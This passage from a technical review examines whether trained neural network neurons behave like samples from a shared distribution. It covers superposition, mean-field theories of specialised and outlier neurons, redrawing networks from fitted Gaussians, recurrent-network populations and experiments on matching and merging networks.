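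Elhage and colleagues used the individual overlaps to attack their own networks. To distort the readout of a feature, they changed the input in proportion to that feature's row in the table of overlaps. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. An attacker therefore needs the individual overlaps, which the three-number theory leaves out.

### The sparse-denoising experiment

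In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob described an experiment on superposition in a layer with a nonlinearity. The input is a long list of zeros with two or three ones, plus a little Gaussian noise, and the network has to recover the clean list. To keep the theory relatively simple, he added no constants to the neurons' inputs and used the unusual nonlinearity tanh(x)³. He also rebalanced the error measure, because under the ordinary squared error a network does nearly as well by always outputting zeros.

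The network had 1,024 hidden neurons and 3,072 features. Each neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight for each feature, which gives about 3.1 million pairs of weights. Vaintrob plotted every pair as a dot in a plane. One large cluster had incoming weights near 0, and smaller clusters had incoming weights near 1.5 or −1.5. Within each cluster, the weights were scattered. For comparison, he trained a network without superposition, which had the same number of weights but more neurons than features. Its weights took only five values, apart from small numerical errors.

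Vaintrob explains the scatter using frustration, a physics term for conditions that can't all be met at once. For example, if three magnets can each point up or down and the energy is lowest when every pair points in opposite directions, at least one pair still has to point the same way. Here, every pair of features should overlap as little as possible, but 3,072 directions can't all be at right angles in 1,024 dimensions. He finds that an essentially random choice works about as well as any. Each weight is zero or nonzero at random, with the same probability throughout, and each neuron has a random sign that all its nonzero weights share.

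The shared signs alter the interference calculation slightly. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, each feature uses about 102 neurons, and two features have about 10 neurons in common, give or take 3. Relative to the 102 neurons, the average overlap is 0.1, not zero. A network can largely subtract an average that is the same for every pair. The variation between pairs is harder to remove, and it is 3.2/102, or about 0.03, as before.

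Once training has fixed the pattern of zeros and signs, some features overlap more than others, and these irregularities push each weight slightly away from the centre of its cluster. Physicists call such frozen irregularities quenched disorder. Vaintrob's theory predicts Gaussian scatter within every cluster in a large enough network. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer ones had further structure and may each have contained two kinds of point. He suggests that the theory misses some subtle structure and that the network was too small for the theory to hold exactly.

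The distribution of weight pairs gives the clusters' positions, sizes and approximate spread, but not the pattern of which weights are nonzero. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, specifying that pattern takes about 1.5 million bits, and reordering all the neurons and features accounts for only about 40,000 of them. In the network without superposition, the solution is unique up to relabelling and sign flips, given the number of neurons that process each feature. With superposition, two equally good networks can have quite different codes, so finding the neurons that carry a given feature requires examining the particular network.

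### Two-particle theories

The single plane of dots is an adequate summary only if the weight pairs are approximately independent. Vaintrob also trained a network with a softmax loss, which is standard for classification, and a more conventional nonlinearity, GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). The weights again formed clusters, but the pairs in one small cluster were correlated with pairs in a larger one. He concludes that the true clusters are four-dimensional and that the theory needs to describe two particles together.

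Such correlations don't appear in the distribution of single weight pairs, just as they didn't for the two binary variables that always differ. They do appear in the joint distribution ρ₂(θ, θ′), which a two-particle theory uses in place of the one-particle product ρ(θ)ρ(θ′). Vaintrob found a more regular arrangement with 768 features and 512 neurons, which he didn't know how to model at all.

Dmitry and Lauren say the work on sparse denoising fits a small extension of mean-field theory. The reader who asked them about superposition had suggested extending the theory either by having many circuits run in parallel on the same neurons or by moving the whole method from neuron space to feature space. Dmitry Vaintrob's answer was closer to the first option. He described the superposed components as independent theories that interact through a "mass term", which in physics is a quadratic penalty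 on the size of a field and here represents interference. He didn't say whether features should replace neurons as the particles, but Cowsik and colleagues show that they can, at least in a model where all features are equivalent.

Vaintrob's later post, *Generalization and infinite width* (2026), develops the idea of parallel circuits. All the circuits in a layer share the same total weight, so each may behave as if it had a much stronger weight penalty than it would alone. Under 1/√N scaling, a circuit that shares its layer with many others could then behave as it would under mean-field scaling. This would help explain why mean-field solutions might appear in networks that don't use mean-field scaling. However, Vaintrob calls the picture a cartoon and says his full analysis of sparse denoising is not yet published. He expects it to combine mean-field behaviour with the Gaussian behaviour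 of fixed-kernel theories, in a way that neither theory can describe alone.

### Partial and full representation

Cowsik and colleagues assume that the network represents all features equally. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, show that this assumption fails when the layer is too narrow. They trained the 2022 toy model on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and the other with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the layer widened, the share of represented features rose continuously to 100%. On both sides of this transition, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

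The transition comes from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature produces an error that doesn't depend on width. Representing it adds interference, whose variance for one feature is approximately

E (v̄² + σᵥ²) (r − N) / (N(r − 1))

Here r is the number of represented features, E is the number of those that are active, and v̄ and σᵥ² are the mean and variance of an active feature's strength. In these experiments v̄² + σᵥ² is 4/3. With E = 50, N = 1,000 and all 10,000 features represented, the variance is 0.06, so the interference is typically about 0.24, compared with an average signal of 1. It shrinks as the layer widens, and representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of order

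E log(F/E)

which is about 265 for these numbers, up to a constant factor. Well above that width, the error falls roughly as 1/N.

The share of represented features, the variance of the interference and the critical width are all statistical quantities. When the features are equivalent, the theory can predict that a network will represent, say, 6,000 of the 10,000, but not whether feature 17 will be among them. This is another case of symmetry breaking, between features, and averaging over training runs would hide it. The features a particular network has kept can be identified by the length of each feature's direction.

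The theory can describe individual features in more detail when some are active more often than others, because a network tends to represent the most frequent features first. Guo and colleagues calculate a leverage score for each feature, which measures how many dimensions it effectively occupies. Frequent features occupy more dimensions and have less interference. Their simplest approximation treats all represented features alike and wrongly predicts that uneven frequencies don't affect the error in very large networks. They had to add the leverage scores to explain why the error falls. Even with these scores, two features of equal frequency remain interchangeable in the theory. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that treating interference as Gaussian discards the fine structure of the directions.

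### The spectrum of feature geometry

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study how feature directions are arranged. They object to treating features as a list of separate directions, because features may share dimensions for a reason. For example, the days of the week might form a circle because their order matters.

The table of overlaps WᵀW changes when someone relabels the features. Ivanov and colleagues instead use the matrix

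WWᵀ = Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ

which is a sum over features and so doesn't depend on their order. Its eigenvectors are the directions that it only stretches, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. An eigenspace contains all the eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue.

Their main example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The matrix has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis. Features in different eigenspaces don't interfere, so the eigenvalues separate the two games. If a direction has length 1 and lies in a single eigenspace, its dimensionality D is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so D is ⅔ for rock and ½ for heads. The five values of D add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

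The list of eigenvalues is a statistical summary of the layer, and networks with similar lists can have quite different arrangements of features. To describe an individual feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate what fraction of its squared length lies in each eigenspace, which they call its spectral measure. This measure shows that rock belongs to the triangle, but paper and scissors have exactly the same measure as rock. Telling the three apart requires knowing their directions and the inputs that activate them.

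Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the values of D add up to the number of hidden dimensions, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, and the totals came close to this maximum. The gaps were largest when features were very rare, which is when superposition is most useful. In those networks, a few features spread across many eigenspaces. Purely random directions also miss the condition, since 3,072 of them in 1,024 dimensions would each have a D of about ¼, for a total of only 768. The classification therefore applies to carefully packed features and may not extend to random codes like those in the sparse-denoising network.

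Ivanov and colleagues confirmed the condition only in toy models, whose hidden layers have no nonlinearity. Rotating such a layer changes the eigenvectors but leaves the eigenvalues and every feature's spectral measure unchanged. These quantities can identify a group of features that interfere with one another, but not the neurons that represent it.

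## Whether one shared distribution can describe specialised neurons

It is unclear whether one distribution can describe all the neurons in a layer once they have specialised, even if the layer has enough neurons to avoid superposition. Two studies have tested this by comparing mean-field predictions with the individual neurons of wide networks trained with noise. In the first, the answer depended on the activation function φ, the nonlinearity that each neuron applies. In the second, a shared distribution roughly predicted when learning would begin, but not how fast the error would then fall.

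### Groups of neurons with a common code

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (*Nature Communications*, 2025) use mean-field scaling and penalise large weights. They generate most of their networks with a sampling algorithm that reaches the same final distribution as long training with noise.

Their simplest task has three classes, A, B and C. Half of the training inputs belong to A, a quarter to B and a quarter to C. The inputs are at right angles to one another and their labels are random, so the network can't learn anything that generalises to new inputs. The task only shows how a layer represents classes it has learned. The network has one output per class, so each neuron has three outgoing weights. A neuron's code is the set of classes that activate it.

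With linear neurons, for which φ(z) = z, the outgoing weights follow a Gaussian distribution. Every neuron responds to all three classes, with strengths that vary smoothly across the layer, so the neurons do not form separate groups. Although these neurons change a great deal during training, the network's average prediction is exactly that of a fixed-kernel network, and only the variation between networks is smaller.

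Sigmoidal neurons, whose responses rise along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, behave quite differently. Their outgoing weights follow the distribution

p(a) = Σ_g p_g δ(a − a_g)

where a is a neuron's list of three outgoing weights, a_g is the list common to all neurons in group g, and p_g is that group's share of the layer. This is a single distribution for every neuron, but it consists of separate spikes.

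The spikes come from the amount of data. With n training examples, the theory gives ln p(a) = −nE(a) plus a constant, where the energy E does not grow with n. The factor n magnifies small differences in depth between the valleys of E, as the factor d did in the calculation of Rubin and colleagues. Several groups can therefore coexist only if their valleys are almost equally deep, and the remaining error again settles at a value that keeps the depths almost equal.

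In a layer of 500 sigmoidal neurons, van Meegen and Sompolinsky found three large groups, with the codes AB, AC and BC, and a small group that responded to all three classes. The theory predicted the positions and sizes of all four groups. Within each group, the neurons' responses vary around a common average, and this variation does not shrink as the layer widens.

The codes also depend on what the outputs have to be. The correct class always had a target output of 1, and changing the target for the two wrong classes changed the groups:

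| Target output for the wrong classes | Codes in the layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC |
| 0.3 | A, AB, AC, BC |
| 0.4 | AB, AC, BC |
| 0.5 | AB, AC, BC, ABC |

The training inputs and classes are of the same kind in every row, so a group of neurons with a common code reflects the whole training problem and need not correspond to a natural category in the data. With a target of 0.5, the groups disappeared when the noise rose above a critical level.

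For the same target, the self-consistency equations also have solutions with only three codes. These solutions have higher energy, and the difference per neuron is multiplied by the number of neurons, N, so a wide network almost never ends up in one of them. Every wide network therefore has nearly the same proportions of each code, and an average over runs describes each run well. This avoids the difficulty with modular addition, where different networks may use different sets of frequencies.

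### Three neurons out of 500

ReLU networks represent the same three classes with three outlier neurons. Each outlier responds to a single class and has a positive outgoing weight for that class and negative weights for the others. The remaining 497 neurons, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the bulk, respond in much the same way to every class.

The bulk cannot separate the classes because all its neurons have the same three outgoing weights. Its contributions to the three outputs are therefore in the same proportions for every input. It can raise or lower the outputs together but can't favour A for one input and B for another.

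An outlier's response and outgoing weights are both of order √N, large enough to preserve its effect in a wide layer. A rough count of the weight penalty shows why ReLU neurons can be outliers but sigmoidal ones can't. Suppose one neuron has to replace 500 neurons whose responses and outgoing weights are all 1. A sigmoidal neuron's response can't exceed 1, so its outgoing weight would have to be 500. The square of that weight is 250,000, compared with a total of 500 for the neurons it replaces. A ReLU neuron can have a response and an outgoing weight of √500 each, so both squares are 500, the same as the totals for the 500 neurons. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out outliers in a ReLU network, but equal totals don't explain why outliers form instead of a group of ordinary neurons.

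The prediction for an input x then has two parts:

f(x) = a₀⟨φ(z(x))⟩ + Σᵢ āᵢ φ(z̄ᵢ(x))

The first is an ordinary mean-field average over the bulk, in which z is a neuron's weighted sum of inputs and a₀ is the common list of outgoing weights. The second adds up the outliers individually, after dividing each one's weighted sum and outgoing weights by √N. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky impose this split by singling out a fixed number of neurons before taking the limit, and the equations then determine how strong each one is.

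One distribution is enough to describe the sigmoidal layer, but the ReLU layer also needs a short list of outlier neurons. Each outlier makes the calculation larger. With 500 training inputs, it adds 503 unknowns (500 responses and three outgoing weights), so three outliers add 1,509, although the symmetry of the toy task removes most of them. The theory also covers only one hidden layer. In simulations with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, both layers had three outliers, but the bulk of the second layer also responded weakly to the classes.

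### Whether neurons swap roles

Exchanging two neurons from different groups gives an equally good network, and noise might move the layer from one arrangement to the other. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested this by continuing to sample after the network had settled and tracking each neuron's code. Neurons wander through all the roles if the permutation symmetry is unbroken, but each keeps its role if the symmetry is broken, because high barriers then separate the reordered solutions.

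Linear neurons moved throughout the Gaussian distribution. In the last hidden layer of sigmoidal networks, neurons kept their codes and their outgoing weights stayed fixed. ReLU outliers never swapped places with each other or with the bulk. The absence of swaps in a finite run shows only that they take longer than the run. For outgoing weights in the last layer, the theory supports the stronger conclusion that swaps practically never happen, because the distribution has practically no probability between its spikes.

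The first layer of a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers was an exception. At any moment its neurons had clear codes, but individual neurons switched from one code to another as sampling went on. Reordering the neurons of the last sample made it look the same as the first. The distribution of responses in this layer has several connected peaks, so a neuron can move between them. The same drift occurred on images of handwritten digits. ReLU networks did not show it, and their first-layer outliers kept their roles.

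This drift matters for interpretability. If a researcher labelled neuron 17 in that first layer as a detector of class A, the label would be wrong after more noisy training, although the network would work as before and the distribution would still be right. In the last layer, a label would remain valid for as long as the run continued, but perhaps not in a new run. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that separate runs of ordinary training also often learn essentially the same features in a layer and differ mainly in which neurons carry them.

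### Images and ordinary training

The toy task has no test inputs, so it can't show whether a code is useful. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky therefore trained networks of 100 neurons on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Sigmoidal neurons again fell into large groups, which mostly responded to new images as they had to the training images. ReLU networks again had three outliers, one per digit, and each also recognised new images of its digit. The theory predicted the ReLU network's outputs accurately even when the researchers ignored the bulk.

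The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With 100 greyscale training images from three of the classes, sigmoidal neurons formed clear groups on the training images, but the groups vanished on new images and the predictions were close to random. A neuron can therefore have a clean code for the training set without having learned anything that generalises. With all ten classes, 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, accuracy on new images reached 45%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the codes carried over to new images to varying degrees. Even on the digits, the networks beat the fixed-kernel prediction mainly because their outputs varied less from one network to another.

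Noise is important for the ReLU result. Without noise on the toy task, sigmoidal neurons still formed the same groups, apart from a few outliers in some runs. But ReLU networks ended with a less sparse code from every starting point the researchers tried, probably because they got stuck in local minima. Even with noise, many neurons coded for the classes early in training, and the weight penalty later reduced them to three.

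In networks with one hidden layer, the penalty on the outgoing weights grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it is 100 times as strong with 50,000 examples as with 500. Without this increase, the outgoing weights would grow with the dataset and undo the mean-field scaling. As far as Van Meegen and Sompolinsky know, this practice is uncommon, and they think that is why nobody had reported such codes before.

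Many ordinary classifiers show neural collapse, in which the last layer's responses to all training inputs of one class become nearly identical and the class averages become equally far apart. The average responses in the sigmoidal and ReLU networks have the same geometry. But rotating the responses preserves this geometry, so neural collapse in a practical network is compatible with large groups of neurons, a few outlier neurons, or no neuron-level code.

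### Nine neurons out of 512

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) study sparse parity, a task with a single feature that is hard to find. The input is a list of 35 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of four of them. Any three of the four relevant inputs give no information about the answer, and there are 52,360 ways to choose four inputs from 35.

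They trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons with noise and a weight penalty, using 1/√N scaling. In the infinite-width limit such a network has a fixed kernel, so any feature learning here depends on finite width. The scaling also changes what counts as an outlier. For a neuron to supply a ninth of an output of 1, its response times its outgoing weight must be about 57 under mean-field scaling, but only about 2.5 under 1/√N scaling.

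Their plain mean-field theory builds on the calculation of Rubin and colleagues. Let m be the share of the target that the network has learned. With unlimited data, the theory draws every neuron independently from a distribution p(w, a) with

−ln p = a²/(2σ_a²) + d|w|²/(2σ_w²) + a²Σ(w)/(2κ²N) − a(1 − m)J(w)/(κ²√N)

m = √N ⟨a J(w)⟩

The first two terms, in which d is the number of inputs and κ is the noise strength, penalise large weights. Σ(w) is the neuron's mean squared response, so the third term penalises strong responses. J(w) is the average product of the neuron's response and the target, so the last term rewards a neuron for matching the part of the target that is still missing. The distribution of weights depends on m, and the second equation computes m from that distribution.

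In the trained networks, m stayed near zero until the dataset reached a critical size, then rose abruptly. The plain theory has a similar transition, while the fixed-kernel theory predicts a smooth rise. Beyond the transition, test error fell quickly in the trained networks but much more slowly in the plain theory.

The plain theory underestimates how strongly a few neurons specialise. After the transition, only nine of the 512 neurons (1.8%) were strongly correlated with the target. Those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31, while most of the layer stayed close to its initial state. The plain theory predicts only a slight increase in the weights on the relevant inputs, and hardly any neurons that are strongly correlated with the target.

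Göring and colleagues explain this with a self-reinforcing process they call input feature selection. Every neuron learns from the same remaining error, but a neuron that starts out better aligned with the target gets larger updates. These improve its alignment, which makes its next updates larger still. As it learns, it reduces the remaining error for the whole layer, so the other neurons receive a weaker signal and the weight penalty shrinks their weights. The neurons therefore compete with one another, unlike in the lottery of He and colleagues, where frequencies compete within one neuron.

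This is plausible, but Göring and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Their evidence is the final distribution of weights, which has the heavy tails such a process would produce. They did not follow individual neurons through training to check whether the early leaders became the final nine.

### A separate variance for each input

Putting the interactions between neurons back would make the theory intractable. Göring and colleagues instead change the weight penalty. In the plain theory, a weight costs the same whichever input it belongs to. In the repaired theory, each input j has its own penalty strength ρⱼ, which depends on the neurons' own weights:

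ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)⟨wⱼ²⟩)

Here ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the mean squared weight on input j. When the constant α₀ is much smaller than N, the penalty is approximately 1/⟨wⱼ²⟩. With 35 inputs, the mean squared weight starts at 1/35 and the penalty at 35. If the mean squared weight on a relevant input grows to 1/7, its penalty falls to about 7, which allows the weights to grow further. Weights on irrelevant inputs shrink and their penalties rise. Statisticians have long used this method, called automatic relevance determination, to identify relevant inputs.

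The feedback resembles input feature selection, but it occurs in the iterations used to solve the equations, and Göring and colleagues do not present it as a model of training over time. It also works through averages over the layer, lowering the penalty on the four inputs for every neuron, whereas in the trained network nine neurons gained large weights on those inputs.

The paper includes a theorem on how much noise the network can tolerate. Learning begins only if κ² is below a critical value, which for a parity of k inputs scales as

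1/√(dk) in the plain theory

1/√k in the repaired theory

The difference comes from the penalty for giving a neuron equal weights on the k relevant inputs. In the plain theory, each of these weights has a penalty proportional to d, so the total penalty is proportional to dk and the critical κ² is proportional to 1/√(dk). In the repaired theory, the penalties on the relevant inputs fall to values that do not depend on d. Increasing the number of inputs d from 35 to 3,500 therefore lowers the critical κ² by a factor of ten in the plain theory but does not change its scaling in the repaired theory.

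The proof assumes unlimited data. It also assumes that, after a few rounds of the calculation, the mean squared weights of the relevant inputs exceed those of the others by an amount that does not depend on d. Göring and colleagues describe this difference as very small, but the condition is hard to meet when d is large. With 3,500 inputs, the mean squared weight starts at about 0.0003, so a gap of 0.01 would be 35 times the starting value. The theorem shows that the repaired theory amplifies an existing difference, but not how a network first finds the four relevant inputs, which is much of the difficulty of parity.

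Göring and colleagues compared both theories' predictions with the test errors of trained networks, using dataset sizes from 10 to 10,000 and seven noise levels, with three networks for each combination. The plain theory somewhat misplaced the boundary between high and low error and made it too gradual. The repaired theory closely matched the boundary's position and sharpness, and also reproduced a region where moderate noise reduces the data needed for learning. They report a similar comparison for a polynomial target that depends on two of 18 inputs.

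The repair suits both targets because they depend on a few of the original inputs. If a target instead varied along one direction spread evenly over all 35 inputs, every input would be equally relevant and separate penalties could not single any out. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work best for sparse targets and leave deeper networks and more distributed features to future work.

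### Homogeneity and independence

The plain theory fails to predict the error because its distribution has the wrong shape, not because all neurons share that distribution. Göring and colleagues instead blame the theory's homogeneity, because drawing all neurons from the same distribution pushes them to align in the same average way. But a single distribution can have 1.8% of its mass in a separate peak, as the mixtures of Rubin and colleagues do. The repaired theory also draws every neuron independently from one distribution, and it fits the error well.

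Independence is a separate problem, and the theory's own equations show how serious it is when so few neurons do the work. With very little noise, a neuron's average outgoing weight for given incoming weights is √N(1 − m)J/Σ. Substituting this into the equation for m gives

m = (1 − m) N ⟨J²/Σ⟩

For a ReLU neuron on four-input parity, J²/Σ is largest when the weights on the four relevant inputs are equal in size and all other weights are zero. If those four weights are all 1, the neuron's response is 4 for one of the 16 combinations of relevant inputs, 2 for four of them and zero for the rest. Then J = (4 − 8)/16 = −¼ and Σ = (16 + 16)/16 = 2, so J²/Σ is 1/32.

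If nine neurons are perfectly aligned and the others contribute nothing, N⟨J²/Σ⟩ is 9/32 and m is only 0.22. To learn 90% of the target, the theory needs 288 perfectly aligned neurons. A real network can use far fewer because its neurons can compute different parts of the target. Eight ReLU neurons compute the parity exactly if their weights on the relevant inputs are (1, ±1, ±1, ±1), with one neuron for each choice of signs. Neurons with an odd number of minus signs have output weight +½, and the others have −½. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the responses of the first group add up to 6 and those of the second to 4, so the output is ½(6 − 4) = 1. Each neuron alone matches the target poorly, but the errors cancel in the sum. Independent draws produce some of the eight types too often and others too rarely, so the errors cancel only when there are many neurons of each type.

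The repair changes which incoming weights are likely, but the equation for m still holds. With unlimited data, the repaired theory can therefore match a low error only if hundreds of neurons align, whereas nine aligned in the trained network. Göring and colleagues report that the repaired distribution has heavy tails like those of the trained networks, but this comparison is qualitative. In their infinite-width limit, the neurons form a single Gaussian cloud stretched along the relevant inputs, with no separate group of specialists. A researcher could use this theory to find which inputs matter and how much data the network needs, but not how many neurons carry the feature.

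Restoring every interaction in a layer of 512 neurons would require tracking 130,816 pairs. The outlier method of van Meegen and Sompolinsky requires tracking far fewer quantities. Its equations fix each outlier's weights given the other outliers, instead of drawing them at random, so the outliers can handle different parts of the task. For the parity network, this method would need 35 incoming weights and one outgoing weight for each of the nine neurons, or 324 numbers, together with one distribution for the remaining 503 neurons. Nobody in either study did this calculation, and the list of weights would stay short only for tasks that a few neurons can handle.

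## Whether trained neurons behave like interchangeable samples

Göring and colleagues and van Meegen and Sompolinsky compared trained neurons with the predictions of a theory. Researchers can also test the sampling idea using only trained networks. Yi and colleagues already proved that the neurons are exchangeable, so these experiments test the stronger claim that a layer behaves like a set of independent draws from one distribution. If it does, new neurons drawn from that distribution should work about as well as the trained ones, separately trained networks should contain similar neurons, and extra width should eventually change very little.

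### Redrawing the neurons of an image network

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, fitted a Gaussian to each layer's weights, and built new networks with weights sampled from these Gaussians.

Redrawing a deep network is harder than redrawing a single layer, because the second layer's weights refer to particular neurons in the first. Once new neurons replace the first layer, neuron 17 responds to something else and the old second-layer weights make no sense. Guth and colleagues therefore worked upwards from the input:

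1. Draw the first layer's weights from a Gaussian with the fitted covariance.
2. Run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation A that brings its responses closest to those of the trained layer.
3. Replace the next layer's covariance C with AᵀCA, draw that layer's weights, and repeat.

The widest trained network, with seven hidden layers, classified 92% of test images correctly. Its redrawn version reached 85%, or 89% after the researchers retrained the final classifier. Most methods with fixed convolutional kernels score below 83% on this task, though Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90%.

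None of the redrawn neurons is a copy of a trained one, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on which neurons the layer contains. The features are still present in the layer's covariance, which records the directions in which its neurons have unusually large weights. Guth and colleagues interpret these directions as the learned features. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, about 30 directions contained the useful part of the weights in a layer of 128 neurons. This is close to the view that features are directions rather than individual neurons.

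Guth and colleagues also looked at how the weights got there. In a layer of 512 neurons, training mostly stretched the whole cloud of neurons along a few directions and barely changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. In symbols, the weights at time t were approximately

W(t) ≈ G C(t)^½

where G is the matrix of initial weights and only the covariance C changes. The initial weights are independent Gaussian draws, and stretching them all in the same way leaves them independent and Gaussian. Undoing the stretch practically recovers the initial weights.

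The architecture helped a great deal, because these were scattering networks, which use fixed filters to detect spatial patterns and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. Ordinary convolutional networks also learn the filters, which become selective for particular orientations and frequencies. A single Gaussian can't reproduce this selectivity. Even for scattering networks, the redrawn versions did worse at smaller widths. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths people use. They connect this with reports of neurons that specialise in recognisable objects, and suggest trying mixtures of Gaussians.

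If a network fails after its neurons are redrawn from the Gaussian, the Gaussian may have the wrong shape, or the trained neurons may have been coordinated in a way that independent draws destroy, like the eight ReLU neurons that together compute a parity. Drawing new neurons with replacement from the trained layer itself could separate these explanations, because it keeps the shape of the distribution and removes only the coordination.

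### Recurrent networks that need several populations

In a recurrent network, neurons feed their responses back to one another, so activity can persist over time. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks and often restrict the matrix of connections to a low rank, which makes it a sum of a few simple patterns. With rank 1, as *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* sets out, the connection from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ/N. The feedback that neuron i receives is then

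mᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the total input to neuron j. As in a two-layer mean-field network, the neurons affect one another only through an average over the layer. Each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its values of m and n and its weights on the external inputs. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) defines a population as a cluster of such points with its own Gaussian distribution.

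In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues trained networks of the lowest rank that could do each task. They then redrew all the neurons from one Gaussian or from several and looked for the smallest number of populations that preserved performance.

| Task | Lowest rank | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the direction of noisy moving dots | 1 | 1 |
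| Compare two frequencies presented one after the other | 2 | 1 |
| Judge either motion or colour, depending on a context cue | 1 | 2 |
| The same kind of task with n contexts | 1 | n |
| Decide whether two stimuli separated by a delay match | 2 | 2 |

The tasks that need several populations are those in which the same stimulus calls for different responses at different times. A short calculation shows why one Gaussian isn't enough for the task with motion and colour. Suppose a neuron's input, leaving out the feedback, is

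h = s_M I_M + s_C I_C + I_cue

where s_M and s_C are the strengths of the motion and colour signals, and the I's are the neuron's weights on motion, colour and the current cue. The layer's contribution to the decision is the average of nφ(h). If n and all the I's come from one Gaussian with mean zero, a standard identity for Gaussian variables gives

⟨nφ(h)⟩ = ⟨φ′(h)⟩ (s_M⟨nI_M⟩ + s_C⟨nI_C⟩ + ⟨nI_cue⟩)

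The cue can change the average slope ⟨φ′(h)⟩, but that slope scales motion and colour equally. The cue can also bias the network towards one answer. It can't make the network weight motion more than colour in one context and less in the other.

When there are two populations of neurons, each has its own average slope. For example, half the neurons might pass on motion and half colour. If the "judge motion" cue drives the colour neurons onto the flat part of φ and cuts their average slope from 1 to 0.1, motion has ten times as much influence as colour. The other cue does the opposite.

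These populations are features in much the sense that interpretability researchers intend, because each is a group of neurons with a definite job. Neurons are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. Dubreuil and colleagues caution that differences in what neurons respond to only sometimes reveal the groups, whereas silencing chosen neurons does reveal them. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* also compares trained and redrawn networks, on a related context-dependent task modelled on the auditory cortex, and again points to a non-random population structure.

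The result is informative only if the number of populations is small, because a mixture with one very narrow Gaussian per neuron would copy the trained network and always succeed. Describing hundreds of neurons with two populations is a real simplification. However, the tasks were small, and the networks had the lowest possible rank, which makes their structure unusually easy to see.

### Matching the neurons of two networks

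If two networks draw their neurons from the same distribution, each neuron in one should have a near neighbour in the other. How near depends on the number of directions, k, in which the neurons' weights vary. For k of three or more, the best one-to-one pairing of N neurons with N others leaves a typical distance of about

N^(−1/k)

relative to the spread of the weights. Halving this distance takes 8 times as many neurons when k is 3, and about a billion times as many when k is 30. So two layers can be perfectly good samples from one distribution and still fail to match neuron by neuron. The layers that Guth and colleagues studied, with their tens of informative directions, may be of this kind. They agreed increasingly well with width after a rotation, which is a looser requirement than a reordering. (For an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, even rotation left errors as large as the responses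 themselves in the last few layers.)

Most matching experiments test the pairing indirectly, by averaging the two networks' weights. They measure the loss barrier, the largest rise in the loss L on the straight line between weights θ_a and θ_b:

B = max over λ of { L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θ_a) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] }

with λ between 0 and 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if B is close to zero. Averaging the weights of unrelated neurons generally destroys what they compute, so a low barrier after reordering looks like evidence that the paired neurons do the same job.

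Entezari and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently wide networks trained from different starting points almost always have a low loss barrier between them under some reordering of their neurons. Ferbach and colleagues later published a proof of linear mode connectivity that uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

The best-known experiments are in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, who trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for reorderings of their neurons that would remove the loss barrier between them. At standard width, a barrier remained. It shrank as the width increased, reaching zero at about 4 times the standard width for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet20. Narrow networks had similar training dynamics despite the barriers, so either the search missed good reorderings or some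 invariance other than permutation matters in narrow networks.

This dependence on width is expected if neurons are samples that become denser as the network widens. But successful matching doesn't by itself favour samples over specialists. In the earlier example, three neurons always divide wheels, windows and doors between them. Two such networks match perfectly after reordering, even though their neurons are fully specialised and coordinated. The failures at standard width are more informative, because networks with one neuron for each of the same features should match there too. Even those failures would be unsurprising if narrow networks had room for only some of the features and learned different ones.

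### Merging networks without matching them

A low barrier may not involve matching neurons. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged independently trained networks without reordering their neurons. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points, for networks 16 times the standard width (32 times for ResNet-20).

| Network and data | No reordering | After reordering |
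|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, pictures of clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These are averages over three merges and vary a good deal from one merge to another, so I wouldn't conclude that reordering hurts.

Wide networks can merge well with no attempt to pair up their neurons. Accuracy also stayed high when Ito and colleagues shuffled the neurons at random before merging.

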